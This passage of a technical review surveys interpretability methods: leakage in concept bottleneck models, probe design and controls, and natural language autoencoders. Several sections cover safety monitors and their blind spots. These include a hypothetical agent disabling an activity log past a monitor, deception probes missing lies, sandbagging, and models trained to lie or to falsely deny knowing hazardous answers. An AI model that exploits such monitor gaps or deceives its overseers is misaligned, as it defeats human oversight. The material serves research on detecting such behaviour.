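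Debot and Marra's remedy penalises differences between the two runs. With a linear head on CelebA, the most accurate model trained with the penalty scored 84.75 per cent, compared with 84.94 per cent without it. With the penalty, the head's largest weights for "young" were on concepts such as grey hair instead of unnamed side-channel units.

The penalty can reduce accuracy much more when the head is too simple, because a side channel can make up for a weak head as well as for missing concepts. Suppose the model must predict whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head can't compute this from the concepts alone, but it can if the side channel indicates whether the first is present without the second, and whether the second is present without the first. On the digit sums, models with simple heads were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

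The score can also be misleading because it gives every input equal weight. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm on 1 per cent of inputs, always because of the side channel, and never raise one in bottleneck mode. Its score would be 0.99, although the concepts contribute nothing to any alarm. The score would be zero if it were calculated only on the inputs that raise an alarm.

### How a correct concept can reveal the answer

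Suppose every photograph of two equally common bird species shows a solid wing pattern. The true value of this concept is always 1, so it can't help tell the species apart. But the encoder outputs 0.90 for species A and 0.99 for species B. Both values are above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the concept is correctly predicted as "present" in every photograph. A head that uses a threshold of 0.945 can also identify the species every time.

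Joint training can reward this leak. Reporting a concept as 0.90 for one answer and 0.99 for the other gives an average concept error of 0.058 nats, compared with 0.010 for reporting 0.99 both times. The error on the answer falls from 0.69 nats to almost zero, so the leak lowers the total loss as long as λ, the weight on concept error, is below about 14. A larger λ tends to shrink the leak but doesn't necessarily stop it. Reporting 0.98 and 0.99 adds only about a tenth as much concept error, and a head with larger weights can still separate the two values.

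When a person confirms that the wing pattern is solid and sets the value to 1, the head predicts "species B" for every photograph. Accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent, even though the concept was already correct.

Parisini and colleagues found a similar case in two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the answer with an accuracy of 1.000. When all the predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. Since nearly every concept was already on the right side of the cut-off, the corrections did little more than remove the extra information in the exact predicted values.

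### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues' main measure, the concepts-task leakage score, compares the predicted value ĉ of each concept with its true value c:

leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y), or zero if this is negative

Here I is mutual information, y is the answer and H(y) is its entropy. In the bird example, the predicted value contains 0.69 nats of information about the species and the true value contains none, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts and detects when one concept's value contains extra information about another.

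Across eight dataset settings, the concepts-task score correlated with the accuracy that models lost under full correction, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was clearly above zero even for models that can't leak.

The experiments also identified common causes of leakage. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a long vector instead of one number, allow even more leakage. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts hardly changes such a model's accuracy on the bird photographs.

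A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts, because the score compares the concept values with the answer and doesn't measure which inputs the head uses. A model with accurate concepts could score zero even if its head relied entirely on a side channel. An auditor therefore needs to measure both leakage and reliance on the side channel.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels across images. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and correlations but no longer contain information about the image or the answer. If the retrained model still predicts the answer well, the information must have leaked. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free CBM, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

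### Locating leaks with decision trees

An average score doesn't show which inputs a leak affects. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate leaks as follows:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from the true present-or-absent concepts. Each leaf holds a group of inputs that the tree can't usefully divide any further.
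2. In each leaf, replace the concepts used on the way there with the encoder's probabilities, and try to grow the tree again with the same minimum number of examples per leaf.
3. If a new split appears, attribute it to leakage, and measure the leak by how much the split reduces uncertainty about the answer.

On the bird photographs, the available concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by checking whether the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70 per cent. This is the same kind of leak as in the example of 0.90 and 0.99. It occurred without joint training. The encoder had been trained on concepts alone, but its confidence happened to differ between the two species.

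Joint training produced larger leaks when Ragkousis and Parbhoo ran the method on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with length, thickness and width as the concepts. In one of the tree's 15 leaves, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 57.7 per cent with a leak of 0.230 bits when the encoder was not jointly trained. With a jointly trained encoder, accuracy reached 80.7 per cent with a leak of 0.968 bits. The jointly trained model leaked in six leaves, and the other model leaked in three.

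The method can also confine leakage to the leaves where it helps, but this recovers little of the lost accuracy. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, accuracy was 46.5 per cent for the tree without leakage, 47.4 per cent for the tree with confined leakage, and 55.6 per cent for a tree that could use probabilities everywhere. The minimum leaf size also limits the method, because a leak that affects only a few unusual inputs produces no new split.

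### The case for allowing some leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argued that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be less accurate. The paper counts side channels as a form of leakage and calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

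- **Sufficiency:** the extra content includes everything the input reveals about the answer that the concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to the answer is in the part of the code that an intervention changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. In the main test, a model trained with this term had 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. It was 73.3 per cent accurate, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM). It predicted the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's linear head used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds. Without the extra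 loss term, only 2.0 matched.

The usual objection to leaky models is that a person reading the concepts can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either, and is less accurate. That is a good argument for using leaky models to make predictions, but the evidence that they remain interpretable is weaker. A reader can't learn much from the five largest weights about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The difference in accuracy also means that the leaky model was right and the leak-free one wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. For many of those, the decisive information probably came from unnamed units.

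The benefit for interventions is also less certain. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help.

For example, suppose the answer is the value of one binary concept, the encoder misreads it on 10 per cent of inputs, and the side channel records each misreading. A head that reverses the concept whenever the side channel records an error is always right. If a person then corrects the misread concepts, the records remain, so the head reverses the corrected values and accuracy falls to 90 per cent. Both conditions hold exactly here, because the side channel adds no information about the answer once the true concept is known, and the error record alone doesn't help predict the answer.

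Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term would penalise this head, because it covers the case where every concept is correct. But people usually correct only a few concepts, and the term doesn't cover partly corrected states. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss term, correcting every concept lowered the average loss slightly. Yet 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through a state that was worse than making no corrections, and harm was more common when the concept set was less complete.

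A further penalty on any correction that raises the loss cut the share to 51.4 per cent and barely changed accuracy. Most of the harm was small, since the largest increase in loss along an order averaged 0.0054 before this penalty and 0.0004 after it. But even when the average is small, a person correcting one case can make a correction that changes the answer from right to wrong.

### Which VAE remedies carry over

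Several remedies for CBMs resemble remedies for posterior collapse, and researchers have tested the main ones.

| VAE remedy | CBM counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker decoder | No side channel | 47.6 per cent accuracy on birds with 22 concepts, against 73.3 with a side channel |
| Weaker decoder | Penalty on using the side channel | Almost no loss of accuracy on CelebA; a large loss on digit sums with simple heads |
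| Word dropout | Side channel switched off for random training batches | Less reliance on the side channel, but a smaller effect than the penalty |
| Code with limited capacity | Hard concepts, which the head receives only as present or absent | Leakage near zero; 46.5 per cent accuracy on birds with a decision tree, against 55.6 with probabilities |

Weakening a VAE's decoder pushes information into the code, as intended, but removing a CBM's side channel can push unlabelled information into the named concepts, where it is harder to notice. Using a simpler head can do the same, as the comparisons with linear heads showed. If the concept set is incomplete, removing the side channel therefore makes sense only with hard concepts, and doing both will make the model less accurate.

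*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) includes a compromise that resembles a VAE's sampled code. The method randomly marks each concept "present" or "absent" according to its predicted probability, then averages the head's outputs over several draws. In the bird example, one draw conveys only about 0.02 nats about the species, instead of 0.69, but averaging many draws conveys more.

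### What a missing concept means for a safety monitor

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, points out that some systems for controlling AI agents are in effect CBMs. Their concepts are a developer's fixed questions about an input. A language model answers the questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

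Suppose the monitor's questions cover deleting files and sending data outside the company, but not switching off the activity log. If an agent tries to switch off the log, a rule based on yes-or-no answers would allow it. A trained head that uses probabilities might block the action, because "sends data outside" happens to score slightly higher in such cases. But a reviewer who sees that no data is leaving would correct that score to zero, and the monitor would then allow the action. A side channel could also block it, but nobody could check the reason.

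Leakage can make the monitor better at detecting problems but less safe to correct. The reviewer can't tell from any version of the monitor that the log is the problem.

Before relying on such a monitor, developers can check whether their concepts are complete enough. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts to see whether any of them predicts the answer well. However, if attempts to switch off the log make up one action in 1,000, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Developers would learn more by listing the individual actions on which the decision changes when they turn off the side channel or round the probabilities to yes or no. A reviewer could then look for a feature those actions share that no question covers. This works only if the full model's decision depends on the missing concept, because otherwise the decision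 stays the same and the action isn't listed.

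## What can a probe overlook, and what can it supply by itself?

A probe can monitor a network without a list of concepts. It has no latent code, so it can't undergo posterior collapse, but it can fail in two related ways. An expressive probe can compute a property from other information in the activation, such as which word is present, even if the network doesn't represent that property. This resembles a strong decoder that models the data without using its latent code. A probe can also overlook a signal when another cue in the training data is enough to predict the labels.

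### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

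| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probes were only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but more than 20 points better on random tags. The large probes' high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

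Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

A control should test for the shortcut a probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

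### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how well it compresses the labels. A sender knows the activations and the labels, while a receiver knows only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels and, directly or indirectly, the probe that predicts them. One version of the message has the length

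KL(β(θ) ‖ α(θ)) − E[log p(labels | activations, θ)]

where θ stands for the probe's weights, α is a fixed prior over them and β is the distribution that training learns. This is the VAE loss with the probe's weights in place of the latents, and the bits-back argument justifies it here too. The KL term now measures the complexity of the probe. Weights that don't help with prediction can return to the prior, and here that is welcome because those weights are surplus capacity.

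In the other version, the sender transmits the labels in batches and never sends the weights. After each batch, both sides train a probe on all the labels so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch. The message is short if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples.

A probe's accuracy and message length can disagree about which task is easier. ELMo's lowest layer represents each word without its context, so it suits the random tags, which depend on the word alone. At this layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on the random tags and only 93.7 per cent on the real ones. But the real tags needed shorter messages: 163 kilobits against 267 with the first kind of message, and 173 against 302 with the second. After training had removed unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers kept 214 and 137 units for the random tags, but only 33 and 49 for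 the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was no higher on the real task in eight of them, but the message was shorter for the real task in all ten.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between the activation R and the property T. Since

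I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average loss,

the probe with the lowest loss on new data gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward conclusion and argue that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they don't define "easily".

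Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. First choose a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in an activation is then

(lowest average loss without the activation) − (lowest average loss with it),

where both terms allow only predictors from that family. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label records whether they match. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero. For probes with a small hidden layer, it is the full 0.69 nats. Computation can also create usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it makes those plans much easier to read.

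The choice of probe therefore depends on its purpose. A monitor that only has to catch lies can use a strong probe, as long as the probe still works on new data. A weak probe gives better evidence for a claim about what the network itself represents. *Pareto Probing* (2020) compares the best accuracy available at each level of complexity instead of choosing one level.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, which reached 74.5 per cent on random tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison when judged by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify also helps with random labels, which violates the control task's assumption that only the probe can learn them.

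*Conditional probing* (2021) measures what an activation adds to a chosen baseline. One probe receives only the baseline, another receives the baseline and the activation, and the difference in their losses is the new usable information. For a lie detector, the baseline could be the words of the reply. If the activation contained no information beyond those words, it would add little or nothing.

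### A strong cue can hide a weak one

The following example is this reference's own. Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, and two coordinates of the activation carry it, with values 10y and y. A linear probe has weights w₁ and w₂, and it fits the labels exactly if 10w₁ + w₂ = 1. A penalty on large weights favours the solution with the smallest norm, which is

w₁ = 10/101 and w₂ = 1/101.

The first coordinate then supplies 100/101 of the output. If new data contains only the second cue, the output drops to 1/101 of its usual size, or about 1 per cent, so the property looks absent.

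Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates makes the failure worse. The probe then has an AUROC of 0.56 on the new data, barely above chance. A probe that read only the second coordinate would reach 0.92, so the signal is present, but the original probe gives it too little weight.

More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two cues would still always occur together. Adding examples with only the second cue would help. In the version without noise, the only weights that fit both kinds of example exactly are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

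### Removing a cue and probing again

To look for signals a probe overlooked, researchers can remove what it used and train another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this repeatedly in *Null It Out*, using iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier, remove each vector's component along the classifier's direction, and train a new classifier on what remains. They stop when no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

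The method was tested on vectors for words with masculine or feminine associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds of removal. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, so a stronger probe could use information that linear probes no longer could. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the removal to information that nonlinear probes can use.

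The number of projection rounds isn't a count of separate signals. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable results with a single projection based on each group's average vector.

Removing the probe's direction can also erase the cue it overlooked. In the two-cue example without noise, the probe's direction is (10, 1), and the training activations vary only along that direction. Removing it leaves nothing for a second probe to find. If the first probe had put all its weight on the first coordinate, the second cue would have survived. A second probe's failure doesn't prove that the first probe used every cue an auditor might need.

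### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A property can be easy to read from an activation without affecting the network's output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They used nullspace projection to remove a property from BERT's final activations, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

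| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe detected the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, but removing that property didn't harm word prediction. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important each property was to BERT.

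The result applies only to one layer and one way of running BERT. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. BERT may also use the property in earlier layers.

A monitor can still work if it reads a by-product of lying that the network never uses. But the network could lie in a new situation without producing the by-product.

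### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Safety probes often do well on data like their training data and much worse elsewhere. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several language models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent on held-out requests from the training datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, accuracy ranged from zero to 43 per cent, so the probes labelled most of them harmless.

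Further tests showed that the probes relied partly on the structure of a request and on alarming words. The researchers had a language model make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in "How to make a bomb". The probes still labelled 63 to 92 per cent of these requests harmful. When the language model also rephrased them, the probes correctly labelled 83 to 100 per cent harmless. The probes also labelled as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

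The probes could have relied on phrasing and vocabulary alone to classify their training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 per cent accuracy on the same kind of data. These experiments show that the probes learned little about harm, but not that the networks fail to represent it. To show that the networks fail to represent harm, a probe would have to fail after being trained on a dataset in which wording doesn't predict the label.

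### Lies that a deception probe misses

Studies of deception come closer to showing whether a signal is absent or the probe missed it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Gemma 2 model instructed to be honest or deceptive. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. On a dataset where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. Training a probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697, although the researchers chose those instructions by their test scores.

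Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate lies from honest replies within most datasets. But each probe could have used cues specific to its dataset, so the probes' success doesn't prove that a general signal for deception exists.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives stronger evidence of an overlooked signal. A probe trained on role-play involving deception had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Restricting the probe to about 15 principal components of the training activations raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832.

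They chose these components using labelled examples from the new datasets, but still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data. The role-play data therefore contained a signal that transfers, and the original probe had relied too much on other signals. Finding the transferable signal is harder without labels from the new datasets. When a language model chose components by how general their descriptions sounded, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

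### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score far below chance even when the model hasn't hidden the truth. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit from its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. On the ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the labels can't determine whether a probe learns to read the bit or the answer.

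A Gemma 2 model trained with rewards lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe fitted only to ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 against the truth on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still readable from the activations, but the first probe's ranking followed the expected answer.

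The second probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have. It may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, a model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, so simple copying can't explain that result. However, the model here was following instructions to deceive and lied less consistently.

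Jayabahu also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Pushing the reward-trained model's activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. As in the BERT experiments, the property could be read from the activations but not used to control the output.

### Lies worded like honest answers

In November 2026, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues) studied models that falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

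To remove this cue, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than random directions. The researchers then built a direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. They put the same denial after every question, so the reply's wording couldn't distinguish the two groups.

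This direction separated lies from identical honest replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third. On those models, the role-play directions had mostly missed a signal. On the fourth model, the signal may be absent, or it may take a form that this direction doesn't capture.

A probe that ranks lies well can still miss most of them at a useful threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and reports an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. A monitor that checks millions of turns might need an even stricter threshold.

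### Probes built on SAE latents

An SAE could help if it put different cues into different latents, because a person could then remove the misleading ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

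One study tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods and picked the best on validation data. With SAE probes included among the options, this rule chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve results when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with changed test data, such as text in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

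Readable latents helped diagnose some failures. One probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" after the text's language changed. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024. But on another dataset the probe needed all eight latents, so pruning isn't a general remedy.

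Some other studies report better results for SAE probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these studies differ in which text positions they use, how they combine tokens and which ordinary probes they compare against. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, SAE probes that combined several tokens seemed to have an advantage, but that advantage shrank when ordinary probes could also combine tokens.

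An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can't add information in Shannon's sense. It could make information more usable for a linear probe, but it also loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. An ordinary probe is therefore the better starting point for a property with labelled examples, as it was for the Othello board states. An SAE is more clearly useful when nobody has labelled the property or knows to look for it.

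## Do text explanations of activations repeat the strong-decoder problem?

A text explainer can report a property that nobody has labelled, because it describes an activation freely or answers any question about it. But it is a language model, so it can write fluent text while using little information from the activation. Explainers that answer questions can repeat the strong-decoder problem almost exactly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) largely avoids this problem because it has to rebuild the activation from its own text, though many of its claims can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good.

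### Training a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the NLA in May 2026, and Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation replaces the token's usual input vector, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It processes the snippets and converts its final state into an estimate of the activation.

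Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the information a language model would probably be representing at the point where each passage stops. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

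Reinforcement learning follows. For open models, each step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The smaller the squared error, the higher the description's reward.
3. The verbalizer's weights change to make the better descriptions more likely, while a KL penalty limits how far it moves from its warm-start version.
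4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

This stage raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### The strong model does the writing

Unlike the strong decoder of a text VAE, an NLA's reconstructor receives only the code, which here is the description. If every description were the same, or if the reconstructor ignored them, the FVE could be no higher than 0. An FVE of 0.7 on new activations therefore shows that the descriptions as a whole carry a lot of information.

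The verbalizer, however, can fill in details from its own knowledge. Suppose an activation shows that a passage is about a Korean dynasty but leaves ten of its kings equally likely. The warm-start summaries came from a model that had read the passage, so they would name the right king. A verbalizer that imitates them will pick one of the ten and be wrong 90% of the time. The wrong name can still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right dynasty. The choice of king resembles a collapsed VAE latent, since it comes from the model's prior and doesn't depend on the activation.

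Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, removing false claims related to the passage harmed it less, and removing unrelated false claims harmed it least. The pattern was noisy, so the reconstruction error is only a weak guide to whether a single claim is true. Claims were more reliable when they described a passage's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

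### A different kind of KL penalty

A VAE's KL term penalizes all the information in the code, because it compares every input's code with the same prior. The NLA's penalty compares the verbalizer's distribution over descriptions of an activation with its warm-start version's distribution for the same activation. Because that reference already depends on the activation, the penalty can be zero while the text is informative. Even if the penalty dominated training, the verbalizer would only return to its warm-start descriptions, with roughly their original FVE.

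The penalty keeps the text readable, but it also makes training less likely to remove any faults the verbalizer learned in the warm start, such as naming a particular king when the activation doesn't determine which one.

### Unsupported claims and useful information

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often explanations make unsupported claims. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text that the target had read. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text either directly contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. For a passage giving the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The spelling of the last two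 suggests that some information about the name still reached the explanation.

An unsupported claim can still be true of the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and NLA explanations had described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply. The message gave little reason to think so, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour. The judge also skipped claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text, so the percentages don't measure errors in the claims that often matter most to an auditor.

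Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs on three open models and saw unsupported claims and writing defects increase as FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. All of these quantities changed during training, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the errors. On Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims. Even in the retrained models, the rate of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, so most of them must come from the warm start.

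The explanations also became more informative about their particular inputs. Lek and colleagues paired 658 passages with similar passages that gave the opposite answer to some question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A judge answered each question using only the explanation of the original passage, then using only the explanation of the other passage. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer in the first case to the probability in the second. If both explanations mentioned only that a book was lent, the score would be zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

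Most of that increase came from mismatched explanations leading the judge to favour the wrong answer. This doesn't indicate a separate fault, because each question has two possible answers, so an explanation that correctly favours one passage's answer must count against the other's. If the judge gives the favoured answer a probability of 80 per cent, a matching explanation gains 0.47 nats over guessing and a mismatched one loses 0.92. The gain from matching explanations, which is easier to interpret, rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, out of a possible 0.69.

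### Information that reconstruction can't reward

Lek and colleagues also proved that the NLA's reward is blind to some information. The activation H and the reconstruction u both have length 1, so

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2H · u.

Let μ be the average of all activations that fit a given description. The best reconstruction points in the direction of μ, and its expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. A more informative description therefore increases the reward only if it increases ‖μ‖.

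Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, which provides 0.69 nats of information. But right and left still average to zero, so the expected error is 2 with or without the description. Real activations will rarely cancel this exactly, and the proof doesn't show how much information NLAs lose in practice.

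Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to tell that the original pointed right. The reward sums the reconstructor's accuracy over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, the informative description earns about 0.69 nats more than the uninformative one.

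This design partly shares the strong-decoder problem, because the reconstructor hardly needs the text when the copy is almost clean. In an early version, swapping in the wrong description changed the error by only 0.003 at a low noise level but by 0.625 at a high one. Adding up the error over noise levels avoids relying on the levels where the text makes little difference, and about 96 per cent of the variation in reward between descriptions came from the middle of the range. The loss also has no VAE-style penalty for informative text.

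The table compares Flow-NLA with the retrained ordinary NLAs. The behaviour score measures how well a judge can predict from the explanation whether the target will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target | Training | Unsupported or contradicted claims (%) | Accuracy on properties of the source text (%) | Behaviour score (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
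| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7 | 79.7 | 74.9 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 72.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3 | 77.5 | 73.6 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 0.75 |

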